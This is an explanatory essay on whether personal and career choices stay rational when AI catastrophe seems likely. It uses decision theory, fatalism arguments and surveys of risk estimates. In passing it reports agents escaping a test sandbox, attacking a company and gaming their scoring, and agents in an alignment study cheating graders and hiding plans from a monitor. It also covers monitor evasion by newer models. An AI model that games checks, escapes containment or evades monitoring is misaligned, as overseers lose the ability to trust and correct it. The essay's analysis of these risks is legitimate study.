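# Rational personal choice when survival depends on unsolved problems

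## What likely catastrophe could take away from a choice

Some people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) believe that it will probably end in catastrophe, and that only solving very hard problems can prevent this. Catastrophe here means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, unless a narrower sense is stated. Their belief raises a question in the theory of rational choice about whether they still have reasons to choose one course of action over another, both in trying to help and in planning their lives.

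David Krueger, who directs Evitable, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, puts the chance that AI will drive humanity extinct above 50 percent, possibly within five years. According to Ημέρα's *Σύνταξη ή Αποκάλυψη;* (2026), he told Business Insider that he had passed up a great deal of industry money to work against the risk, had decided not to have children and spent no time on planning for retirement. His belief does not obviously support these decisions. A person with the same belief could argue that the remaining years would go better with a high salary and a family. Mint's *If AI could end humanity, why save for retirement?* reports that some researchers with equally high estimates of the risk still save for old age.

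### Two unsolved problems

Alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Engineers train modern systems, largely by rewarding outputs that score well, instead of programming their goals directly, and a system can learn to raise its score in ways that nobody wanted. In July 2026, agents built by OpenAI escaped the isolated environment of a cybersecurity test and attacked the company Hugging Face. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, mainly to learn how the test was scored and game it, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

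People can recover from a failure like that as long as they can still switch the system off. Pessimists worry about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement* reports that Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks such a system could evade oversight, improve itself and build what it needs to run without people. Nobody could then correct a mistake in its goals. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that researchers do not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and are not clearly on track to solve the problem. But he also said that the risk from today's models remains low, as Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* reports.

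Global coordination means that states and companies agree on limits and keep to them, though each is tempted to break them alone. Alignment research takes time, and a company that slows down for it may lose its lead to a rival that does not. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 treaty proposal, says that avoiding extinction would take "global coordination encompassing all relevant companies and governments", since one developer outside the agreement might be enough to defeat it. An expert cited in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks this could be even harder than negotiating the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, partly disagrees. According to SMARTmania, he told Reuters that the companies overstate how far this is purely a coordination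 problem and that they could stop unilaterally. If he is right, a few company boards could resolve part of the problem without an agreement between rivals, but have so far chosen not to.

Solving either problem would partly make up for not solving the other. If everyone used a reliable method of alignment, fast development would be much less dangerous, and if a ban on superintelligence held, there would be more time to find such a method. This pessimist expects neither problem to be solved in time.

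### The difference between two options

Decision theorists usually compare risky options by expected value, which they calculate by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Suppose a woman of thirty can either save a sum of money for old age or spend it this year. Measured in units of how much she cares, the savings will be worth 30 if she reaches old age and nothing if a catastrophe comes first. Spending the money is worth 10 either way. If she gives survival a 40 percent chance, saving has an expected value of 0.4 × 30 = 12, against 10 for spending, so she has a reason to save even though she thinks she probably won't survive to use the money.

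If survival is worth 1,000 units to her apart from the money, and catastrophe is worth −1,000, the value of each option changes by 0.4 × 1,000 − 0.6 × 1,000 = −200. Saving then comes to −188 and spending to −190, so the difference between them is still 2. It would still be 2 if the catastrophe were ten times worse, because whatever the two options have in common cancels out.

People have reason to choose one option over another because the options differ in value, and a bad general outlook does not by itself reduce that difference. It can change which option is better. At a 20 percent chance of survival, saving is worth only 6, so she should spend the money, but she still has a reason to choose one option over the other.

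Some choices, above all the choice of a career, might also shift the chance of survival itself. Write p for the chance that humanity survives if she takes a given option, S for the value of the option if it does, and C for its value if it does not:

Expected value = p × S + (1 − p) × C

A likely catastrophe could take away her grounds for choosing in three ways.

Her actions might not change p. This would follow from fatalism, the belief that the outcome will be the same whatever anyone does, but not from pessimism, the belief that a bad outcome is likely. Soares puts the chance of extinction within ten years above 50 percent, yet according to Mint he told an interviewer, "I don't think it's inevitable". Even if humanity could still change the outcome, one person's contribution might make no difference. Either way the loss is limited, because the woman with the money had a reason to choose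 between saving and spending even though she never supposed that either would change p.

The things worth choosing might lose their value. In Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026), one contributor to a collection on resilience calls all other efforts at resilience "meaningless if humanity goes extinct". Taken strictly, this sets C to zero for those efforts but doesn't change S, so they keep some expected value as long as survival is possible. A more troubling version would hold that a book or a line of research gets part of its value today from the people who will take it up later. If so, expecting that nobody will take it up could reduce the work's value even while its author is still doing it.

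The agent might instead be unable to rank her options, or unable to act on the ranking. She may have no number to use for p. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, said of the risk that "Nobody knows how to estimate it", although he called 10 percent within a decade not unreasonable in the same interview, quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Or she may know which option is better but feel too much dread to pursue it. An argument can supply a missing ranking without restoring her will to act.

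### How likely people think catastrophe is

All this assumes that catastrophe is likely, which many informed people deny. People in the field call a person's own probability of such a catastrophe from AI their P(doom). *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) explains the term as a wry abbreviation of "probability of doom". Published figures run from almost zero to almost one. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or any existential catastrophe. A reader can learn very little from a figure without knowing its wording and time span.

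AI Impacts, a research group, has polled AI researchers since 2016. Its latest round, run in December 2024 and published in September 2026, asked about the chance of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", in the 2023 wording that *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces. The median answer was 10 percent and the mean 18.3 percent, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The median in 2023 was 5 percent. The question gives no date, so someone who expects disaster in 2030 and someone who expects it in 2300 can give the same answer. Aaron Scher of MIRI, in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), described the median view as a 10 percent chance "that this technology kills us all", which overstates the result because the question also covers disempowerment.

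Only about a tenth of the invited researchers replied, and the surveyors think that staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented. Critics of the 2023 round, in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, objected to how the question was framed. In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts answers doubts about its method by noting that four differently worded questions produced similar medians. That is a fair answer to a complaint about wording, but it doesn't show what researchers worry about unprompted. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, also described by Portfolio, only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer freely. The two results are compatible, since a person can give extinction a one in ten chance and still worry more about something else. The results also depend heavily on who answers. Before a public event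 on the subject at Harvard, the audience answered nearly the same question with a median of about 50 percent, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes much of the gap to self-selection.

Forecasting panels give lower figures, but for a different event. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of the people alive within five years. The median expert said 0.3 percent by 2030, 2 percent by 2050 and 5 percent by 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with a strong forecasting record, said 0.1, 0.88 and 2.4 percent. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, reports these figures, which assume no particular pace of progress. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that when the pace was specified, the experts' figure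 for 2100 was 2 percent if progress to 2030 is slow and 10 percent if AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans. The event is far milder than extinction, which makes the low figures more significant. But it excludes a future in which AI takes permanent control and kills few people, which would count as a catastrophe in the sense used here.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows how much the threshold for catastrophe matters. The 272 experts surveyed in late 2025 judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10 percent likely to have catastrophic outcomes by 2030, but a million deaths or a financial loss of 100 billion dollars was enough to qualify. Both this result and the panel's 0.3 percent by 2030 could be reported as the chance of catastrophe, but they hardly conflict because their thresholds differ.

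Smaller polls show how divided researchers are. Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control, before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at Chalmers put the probability at 60 to 80 percent, others called the risk low and the evidence very weak, and a third group thought too little is known for any estimate. In October 2026 Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers, and more than four in ten put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at at least 10 percent. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* adds that about 70 percent of the researchers Cybernews surveyed think superintelligence will need a technological breakthrough first.

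Individuals who have given figures in public are further apart still.

| Person | Outcome and time span | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, University of Louisville | Extinction within a century, unless humanity changes course | 99.9% | Mint |
| Zvi Mowshowitz, Balsa Research | Catastrophe or extinction in his lifetime | about 70% | Mint |
| Nate Soares, MIRI | Extinction within ten years | over 50% | Mint |
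| Geoffrey Irving, formerly OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Extinction, no time span given | about 50% | SMARTmania |
| Adam Gleave, FAR.AI | Catastrophe or extinction within several decades | 15% | Mint |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | AI kills all humans within ten years | over 10% | Financial Express |
| Yann LeCun, formerly Meta | "Doom", no time span given | under 0.01% | *The AI Risk Spectrum* |

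Yampolskiy's figure is conditional on humanity carrying on as it is, so it is a poor guide to what would happen if people acted on his warning. LeCun, at the optimistic end, thinks the biggest danger is capture and centralised control of AI, because AI "will mediate all of our information diet", as TVW quotes him. Other optimists argue that companies test and monitor their systems closely enough to prevent disaster, and that even a very strong AI would need humans to build and control things in the physical world. They also point to nuclear power, the population explosion and the Y2K bug, where people fixed the problems as they emerged. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) sets out their case. These precedents are real, but they support effort at least as much as calm, since programmers put a great deal of work into the Y2K bug before it could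 do much harm.

The disagreement also doesn't come down to who happened to answer a poll. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an earlier project in which 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about AI worked on the question together. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, more than 160 times the sceptical group's 0.12 percent.

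Readers can ask what follows from the pessimist's belief without settling this dispute. If catastrophe is likely and the way out is very hard, what reasons for choice remain? The question concerns anyone who gives the "if" some weight. A reader might think there is one chance in ten that Krueger is right and nine in ten that LeCun is. Ignoring differences in what the two men mean by catastrophe, her own probability of it is then at least 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.0001, or about 5 percent. If her options are equal in value in those cases, and nothing she does now could make such cases rarer, she can ignore them and choose as though the future were secure. Otherwise, the pessimist's question also bears on her choice.

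## Inevitable, impossible or only hard

Someone who calls an AI catastrophe unavoidable may believe it will happen whatever anyone does, which is fatalism. But people also say this when they think alignment has no solution, or only that it is very hard and time is short. A person can hold any one of these beliefs without the others, and they have different consequences for what she should do.

Doctors can almost never save a rabies patient once symptoms appear, yet people who get prompt treatment after a bite hardly ever die of the disease. Similarly, if nobody could align superintelligence, humanity could still survive by not building it. Roman Yampolskiy comes close to this position. He has argued for years that nobody can control superintelligence, but he allows that humanity could still change course.

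Alignment may also have a solution that nobody finds in time. In that case, the catastrophe would have been avoidable, perhaps with more work or more time.

### The lazy argument

Greek philosophers called one argument for fatalism the *argos logos*, the lazy or idle argument, because anyone who accepted it would give up acting altogether. Cicero, in *de Fato* (*On Fate*, 44 BC), applies it to a sick person who wonders whether to call a doctor. The Latin text, which *The Lazy Argument* prints with a close translation, has three premises and a conclusion:

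1. If you are destined to recover from this illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If you are destined not to recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
3. One or the other is destined.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

Cicero points out that the argument can be made without mentioning fate, by starting from the claim that "you will recover" has been either true or false from all eternity. Someone who doesn't believe in fate can therefore still fall for it, for instance by reasoning that AI either will or won't end in catastrophe and that her efforts are pointless either way.

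Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in the third century BC, believed that everything happens by fate, so he could not deny the third premise. He objected to the words "whether or not" in the other two. Some events may be fated on their own, such as the day of Socrates' death. But it cannot be fated that Laius will father Oedipus whether or not he sleeps with his wife, or that the athlete Milo will compete at Olympia whether or not he has an opponent. Cicero reports that Chrysippus called such events "confatal", because fate includes the outcome only together with the acts that lead to it. Likewise, a patient may be fated to recover by calling a doctor, and then it is false that she would recover whether or not she called one.

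This shows that a fixed future would not make actions useless. Whether it gives the patient a reason to make up her mind is less clear, since her decision to call the doctor would be fated too. *Alexander of Aphrodisias' Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism* (2022) concludes that Alexander, an ancient follower of Aristotle, misunderstood the Stoics in most of his objections, but that his own version of the lazy argument does count against them. A Stoic could answer that the patient does not know what is fated, and that thinking it over is one of the steps that lead to the fated call. Carneades, another critic of the Stoics, argued that if prior causes fixed everything, nothing would be in our power, and since some things are in our power, not everything happens by fate. The pessimist doesn't have to settle this dispute about free will, because neither side gives the patient a reason to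 stay away from the doctor.

*On the 'standard' argument for fatalism* identifies Cicero's argument with one that philosophers still debate. Michael Dummett discussed a form of it that was popular in London during the Second World War bombing, in *Bringing About the Past* (1964). When the siren sounds, a man sets off for the shelter. A fatalist tells him that he will either be killed by a bomb or not, and that his precautions will be ineffective if he is and superfluous if he isn't.

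Dummett locates the mistake in the word "superfluous". He lets the fatalist infer "If you do not take precautions, you will not be killed" from "You will not be killed". This inference requires a loose reading of "if", on which a conditional is true whenever its second half is true or its first half is false. Suppose the man goes to the shelter and it saves him. Then "If you do not take precautions, you will be killed" is also true, because he does take them. Since both conditionals are true, the fatalist cannot use the first to show that the shelter was superfluous, meaning that the man would have survived without it.

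Dummett accepts the other half of the argument, that if the man is going to be killed, any precautions he takes will be ineffective. A pessimist who is fairly sure that things will end badly can't conclude from this that precautions are pointless, because it applies only to the precautions someone actually takes. A man who stayed in bed and died there took none, and the shelter might have saved him. Even a correct prediction of catastrophe would show only that the efforts people made were not enough, not whether more effort, or a different kind, would have worked.

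Certainty that humanity will not survive is the one belief that rules out trying to save it. Dummett observes that if I can predict that an event will not occur, I cannot consistently believe that I can bring it about. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 90 percent can still see herself as able to save humanity. Her forecast may even rest on the expectation that most people will do too little, which would be an odd reason for doing too little herself.

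### An option that looks better in every case

Dominance, a respectable principle in decision theory, can produce the same mistake. Under this principle, if one option is better than another in every possible state of the world, a person should choose it. Suppose someone values survival at 100 units and would lose 0.5 units by making an effort to help.

| | Humanity survives | Humanity does not survive |
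|---|---|---|
| Make the effort | 99.5 | −0.5 |
| Make no effort | 100 | 0 |

Suppose also that humanity has an 11 percent chance of survival if she makes the effort and a 10 percent chance if she doesn't. Her expected value is then 0.11 × 100 − 0.5 = 10.5 with the effort and 0.10 × 100 = 10 without it. She should therefore make the effort, even though dominance seems to recommend against it because making no effort is better by 0.5 in both columns.

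Dominance is a safe guide only when the choice does not affect how likely each state is, and here the columns are the very thing she is trying to influence. The principle works again if the columns describe facts that her choice cannot change:

| | Survival either way (10%) | Survival only with the effort (1%) | No survival either way (89%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the effort | 99.5 | 99.5 | −0.5 |
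| Make no effort | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The expected values are still 10.5 and 10, but now neither option is better in every column. In 99 cases out of 100 her effort is wasted, as the fatalist says, but in the remaining case she gains enough to outweigh the effort wasted in the others. The fatalist is in effect claiming that the middle column has zero probability, in which case making the effort would lower her expected value to 9.5. That is a claim about how the world works, and nobody can establish it by observing that humanity will either survive or not.

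The table leaves out the real possibility that her effort does harm. Safety research might speed up the development of AI, for example. With these numbers, her effort has to produce a net increase of more than half a percentage point in the chance of survival.

She doesn't need a guarantee. Dummett makes this point with a tribal chief who dances so that young men on a distant hunt will be brave. The chief can admit that the dance sometimes fails and still have a motive, as long as he believes that dancing makes their bravery more probable. Philosophers disagree about whether a mere correlation is enough to give him a motive when the act cannot cause the outcome. That disagreement doesn't apply to the example here, because the effort causes the extra 1 percent.

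### Tractability

Whether an effort to solve a problem changes the probabilities depends on the problem. People who compare causes for charity or a career often use a framework of importance, neglectedness and tractability, which the charity evaluator GiveWell and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours helped to spread. When each factor has a precise definition, the three multiply to give the good that one more unit of effort would do:

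(good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share solved ÷ percentage increase in effort) × (percentage increase in effort ÷ one extra unit of effort)

The three factors are importance, tractability and neglectedness. Tractability is the share of a problem that people can expect to solve with a given increase in effort. This share is easy to picture for malaria nets, since half of the nets protect about half of the people. Half a solution to alignment could be worth very little, so for such problems it makes more sense to measure tractability as the increase in the chance of solving the whole problem.

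The definition leaves out the overall chance of success. Doubling the effort on a problem with a 5 percent chance of being solved might raise that chance by 3 percentage points, while doubling it on a problem with a 90 percent chance might add almost nothing because the work is already under way. "Hard" and "intractable" therefore mean different things, and someone who infers one from the other needs an argument about what more effort would achieve.

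### When nobody knows how hard a problem is

Such an argument is difficult to give for research problems, because nobody can say in advance how much work they need. An aid agency can estimate fairly well the cost of giving every child a laptop, but nobody knows how hard it is to build an economical fusion reactor, prove the Goldbach conjecture or write down a concrete description of human values. Owen Cotton-Barratt, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, used these examples in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), where he proposed a simple model for such problems.

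He supposes that a problem has a threshold D. People solve it completely once they have put in D units of effort, and not at all before then. Nobody knows D, even to the nearest power of ten. As a rough test of this ignorance, he suggests that no tenfold range, from X to 10X, should seem more than about 30 percent likely to contain D. Someone this ignorant can treat D as log-uniform, which means that every doubling of effort within the plausible range has the same chance of reaching the threshold. If the range runs from x to y, then:

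Chance of success before total effort reaches z = ln(z/x) ÷ ln(y/x)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that solving alignment takes somewhere between 10,000 and 10 million researcher-years, and that the first 10,000 have failed. The chance that the next 10,000 will succeed is ln 2 ÷ ln 1,000, or about 10 percent. One percent more effort, or 100 researcher-years, adds about 0.14 percentage points to the chance of success. If total effort doubled twice, to 40,000 researcher-years, the chance would be about 20 percent.

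The result depends little on the upper end of the range. If the problem might need as much as 10 billion researcher-years, a thousand times the original limit, the next doubling still has a 5 percent chance. In a second article, *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt gives tractability as p ÷ ln(y/z), where z is the effort so far and p is the chance of solving the problem by the time total effort reaches y. He argues that, because of the logarithm, even a bad mistake about how much work remains will rarely change the answer by more than about a factor of ten. He applies the formula to fusion, assuming annual spending of 5 billion dollars, an annual benefit of 1,000 billion and an even chance of success by the time total spending reaches 100 times the amount so far. Each extra dollar then brings about 22 dollars of benefit.

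This is a model of ignorance, and people who know more should depart from it. At the start of the Covid pandemic, for example, it was clear that a second million dollars could not produce and distribute a vaccine for the world, while a second hundred billion might. Cotton-Barratt himself describes problems with a large routine component, which luck cannot shorten, and problems with a slow but certain method, which limits their difficulty. He also treats all effort as interchangeable. The general pattern has some support, as his overview of the series describes examples of whole research fields in which returns have been roughly logarithmic. But a tenth per doubling is only a starting point for someone with no better information about alignment.

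The value of solving alignment also depends unusually heavily on timing. Cotton-Barratt assumes that people will probably solve a soluble problem eventually, so extra work mostly brings the benefits forward. For fusion, that means some more years of cheap energy. But an alignment solution may have to arrive before superintelligence to be of any use, so a delay of even two years could remove all its value. Slowing AI development would therefore be another way to gain doublings, because researchers could do more work before the deadline.

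The deadline also undermines a lazy argument that might tempt researchers, that their own work is pointless because someone will find a solution to alignment anyway if one exists, and nobody can if none does. The claim that someone will find it anyway has the same defect as the prophecy about Laius, because it ignores the work needed to find a solution, and how soon people find one depends on how much they work.

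Toby Ord, a philosopher at the same institute, examined when work on existential risk does the most good. People can see more clearly what is needed when the danger is close. But early work can set a field's course and help it grow, and some research must be done in sequence, no matter how many people work on it. This limits the model above, because doubling the number of researchers in the final year is not the same as having a second year. According to a technical report by the Future of Humanity Institute (2015), which builds on both men's work, returns also diminish as work accumulates. An extra unit of work is therefore worth more if the solution is needed early, when little has been done. A short deadline can thus raise the value of a year's work done now, even though it lowers the chance of success.

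### When there may be no solution

The example so far takes for granted that a solution exists. Cotton-Barratt notes that some problems turn out to be impossible, and the model can take account of this. Let q be the probability that no solution exists, judged after the first 10,000 researcher-years, and let F be the chance that work would have failed up to the present point if a solution does exist. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities on new evidence, then gives:

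Chance that no solution exists = q ÷ (q + (1 − q) × F)

If q is 20 percent, the next doubling has an 8 percent chance of success (0.8 × 10) instead of 10 percent. If work continues to 100,000 researcher-years without success, a third of the logarithmic range is used up, so F is two thirds. The chance that there is no solution then rises to 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.667), or about 27 percent.

The table continues the calculation. Its last two columns drop the upper limit of 10 million and assume that, if a solution exists, each further doubling has a 10 percent chance of finding it, however long people have failed. Cotton-Barratt discusses this kind of distribution, a Pareto distribution, as an alternative.

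| Researcher-years without success | No solution exists (limit of 10 million) | Next doubling succeeds (limit of 10 million) | No solution exists (no limit) | Next doubling succeeds (no limit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20% | 8.0% | 20% | 8.0% |
| 100,000 | 27% | 10.9% | 26% | 7.4% |
| 1 million | 43% | 17.2% | 33% | 6.7% |
| 5 million | 71% | 28.6% | 39% | 6.1% |

Continued failure always makes it more likely that no solution exists, but slowly. A hundred times as much work raises the figure only from 20 percent to 43 or 33 percent. Whether failure raises or lowers the chance that the next doubling of work will succeed depends on the assumed shape of the range. With a fixed upper limit the chance rises, because any solution must lie in the shrinking part of the range that is left. This rise results from the limit itself, which few people could justify for alignment, and without it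 the chance slowly declines. In both versions, the lack of success so far is far from showing that further work is useless.

A high enough starting value for q would show it. Someone who is 99 percent sure that no solution exists gives the next doubling only about one chance in a thousand. Cotton-Barratt contrasts the perpetual motion machine, for which p is so small that the tractability disappears, with sending people to other stars, which may well be possible but certainly isn't close. People dismiss perpetual motion because conservation of energy, one of the best-confirmed laws in physics, excludes it, not because inventors have failed so often.

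No accepted law rules out alignment. Some arguments that nobody can control superintelligence start from Rice's theorem, a result in computer science which implies that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will behave in a specified way. This rules out a universal test for safe programs, but engineers can still build a particular program whose behaviour they can verify, as they already do for some small pieces of critical software. Whether anyone could do this for something as large and opaque as a modern AI system depends on how difficult it is.

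### Whether alignment allows a second try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, and Nate Soares argue that alignment is much harder than an ordinary research problem. Engineers usually make a technology safe by building it, watching it fail and repairing the fault. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they accept that developers can do this with AI systems too weak to take over. But the developers' alignment method must then work on the first system that is strong enough, which will differ from all the systems they tested it on, not least in being able to take over. If the method fails then, nobody will be left to try another. The book compares the task to launching a space probe, which engineers cannot bring back for repairs.

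Yudkowsky thinks alignment is possible in principle. In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, he wrote that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He expects humanity to fail because he thinks it will have neither the textbook nor a chance to learn from its mistakes.

If he and Soares are right, the model of unknown difficulty is too optimistic. Cotton-Barratt's way of learning from failure assumes that researchers would recognise a success. With alignment, a method could pass every available test and still fail when it matters. The chance of success is then the chance of finding a promising method multiplied by the chance that it works at its first serious use. If the next doubling has a 10 percent chance of producing such a method, and the method has a 50 percent chance of working, the chance of success is 5 percent.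 Having no second try makes success less likely, but effort can still raise both chances, for instance by improving predictions of how a method will carry over to stronger systems.

A lot also depends on how sharp the divide is between systems that cannot take over and systems that can. If abilities grow gradually and unevenly, developers may see failures serious enough to learn from and small enough to survive. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was arguably one. A defender of the book would answer that a more capable system might behave well until it could win, so the failures people observe come from systems that were not capable enough to hide them. Evidence from weak systems therefore cannot easily confirm or refute the argument.

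Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell who later worked on AI risk, made an opposing case in *Success without dignity* (2023). He described how humanity might avoid catastrophe without a great breakthrough or unusually careful developers. Fairly basic methods, such as more accurate feedback in training, deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour and AI systems that check one another, might be enough to align systems of roughly human ability. Developers could then set large numbers of these systems to work on aligning their successors. Karnofsky denied that failure was close to certain, but he did not predict success. He thought it would take some luck and that the risk remained serious.

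### Evidence from 2026

Karnofsky's story was speculation in 2023, but developers can now test parts of it. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), Anthropic studied whether its Claude models could help with scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems smarter than their supervisors. Claude looked for ways a weak model could train a stronger one, as a stand-in for people training superhuman systems.

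A larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), followed in August. In it, AI agents tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and reward hacking (exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants). Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each behaviour in parallel. They had up to 48 hours to repeat a cycle of reading the literature, proposing a training method, trying it on a small open model for about half an hour and seeing its scores. They could not see the test questions or copy the behaviour of a stronger model, and the experimenters rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

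According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top-ranked method also improved results on a test the agents had not been told about, which makes it less likely that they had only learned to get high marks from the scorers. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

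The comparison with people is weaker than it looks. On deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap, while six experienced researchers closed 20 percent on average. But the agents' best method was only 20 percent ahead of the best human proposal. The researchers had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so it is partly luck. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct contest.

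The costs may matter more for the pessimist. An agent cost about 4 dollars an hour to run, while the human researchers received 150 dollars an hour. If agents' work counts towards the total in the model of unknown difficulty, a field could double that total several times in a short period, including doublings that nobody could have paid for in human labour. The past rate of progress may therefore be a poor guide to the future rate.

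But it only helps if agents can do the missing work. Cotton-Barratt warns that one part of a problem may contain nearly all of its difficulty, so progress on the other parts hardly helps. The August study covered failures that researchers had already described and could measure with public tests. Chen and colleagues point out that agents have no target when a failure is new or very rare, and that some failures may appear only after an agent has worked independently for days, which makes experiments slow. They fear that alignment could therefore improve more slowly than capability. They also cite a 2026 paper by Aleksandr Bowkis, Geoffrey Irving and others, who argue that automated research can be dangerous where people have to judge the results, because people's judgement is flawed and they miss errors.

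In another part of the study, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 had to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not received most of its alignment training. Within about 60 hours it found a method that closed 65 percent of the gap in simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour. The released model, which had Anthropic's full training, closed 72 percent. This result comes closest to Karnofsky's idea that each generation could help to align the next. But the two models scored 156 and 158 on the index of general ability used in the study, a very small step compared with the one that worries Yudkowsky and Soares.

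A monitoring system also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a lucky score, but ten built training data that imitated the tests, and eight tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the methods that the study reports as successes came from cheating. The monitor could read the agents' chains of thought, the working that a model writes out before it answers. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its chain of thought, but says this might not be true of future models.

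A few days later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"* quotes the model's September documentation, which reports "a substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor its chain of thought compared with earlier models. OpenAI's safety overview concludes that models of this class could evade the company's monitors under adversarial conditions, though that finding comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade them. The company found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and its tests suggest that Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to break security and safety restrictions.

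Astra seems to behave better than the model before it, but outsiders and OpenAI have become less able to check why. A pessimist like Yudkowsky would think the loss outweighs the gain. An aligned system would behave well in tests, but so would a capable misaligned system that can tell when it is being tested, and readable reasoning is one of the few ways to distinguish them. Someone with Karnofsky's view would see the better behaviour as real progress, but the plan to use AI systems as alignment researchers depends on catching them when they cheat.

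Researchers can reduce known failures quickly and with few resources, and nothing they have found suggests that alignment is impossible. These results therefore don't support calling the problem hopeless because it is unsolved. They give equally little support to the belief that ordinary methods will be enough, since they barely address the first use of those methods on a far stronger system.

The difficulty of alignment also depends partly on what developers choose to build. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which run information through the same layers of a network repeatedly, so more of the computation can take place without written words. Several safety experts told the magazine they were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former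 OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard for readable reasoning. AI companies could keep alignment from becoming harder by agreeing on such a standard, whereas mathematicians cannot make the Goldbach conjecture easier to prove by agreeing on one.

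## What a small improvement is worth when the odds are poor

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published a post announcing "Death with Dignity" as MIRI's new strategy. He wrote that humanity was almost certain to fail at alignment. He suggested that people who found this discouraging should stop fixing their hopes on survival and try to help humanity die with slightly more dignity. He measured dignity by the log odds of survival, so a project that doubled a tiny chance of survival would earn one bit of dignity, even if the chance remained tiny.

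The date left some readers unsure how much of this was a joke. A colleague at MIRI explained in a comment, which Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed, that only the title and the last answer were jokes. The title was a joke because being pessimistic is not a strategy, and the last answer pretends that the whole post is an April Fool's joke. The pessimism and the suggestion about dignity were sincere. The colleague added that MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk, and that not all of its researchers put the chance of success below 5 percent.

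### Odds and the logistic curve

The odds of survival are the chance that humanity survives divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 10 percent chance means odds of 1 to 9. Log odds are the logarithm of this ratio. Adding one bit to the log odds doubles the odds, which turns 1 to 9 into 2 to 9, or a chance of about 18 percent.

A graph of the chance of survival against the log odds is an S-shaped line, the logistic curve. It is almost flat at both ends and steepest in the middle. If p is the chance of survival, the slope is:

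Gain in probability per unit of log odds = p × (1 − p)

The unit in this formula is the nat, which is based on natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits. The slope is accurate only for small changes, so the table gives the effect of one whole bit.

| Chance before | Odds before | Odds after one bit | Chance after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 18 to 1 | 94.7% | 4.7 |
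| 50% | 1 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 2 to 9 | 18.2% | 8.2 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 2 to 99 | 1.98% | 0.98 |
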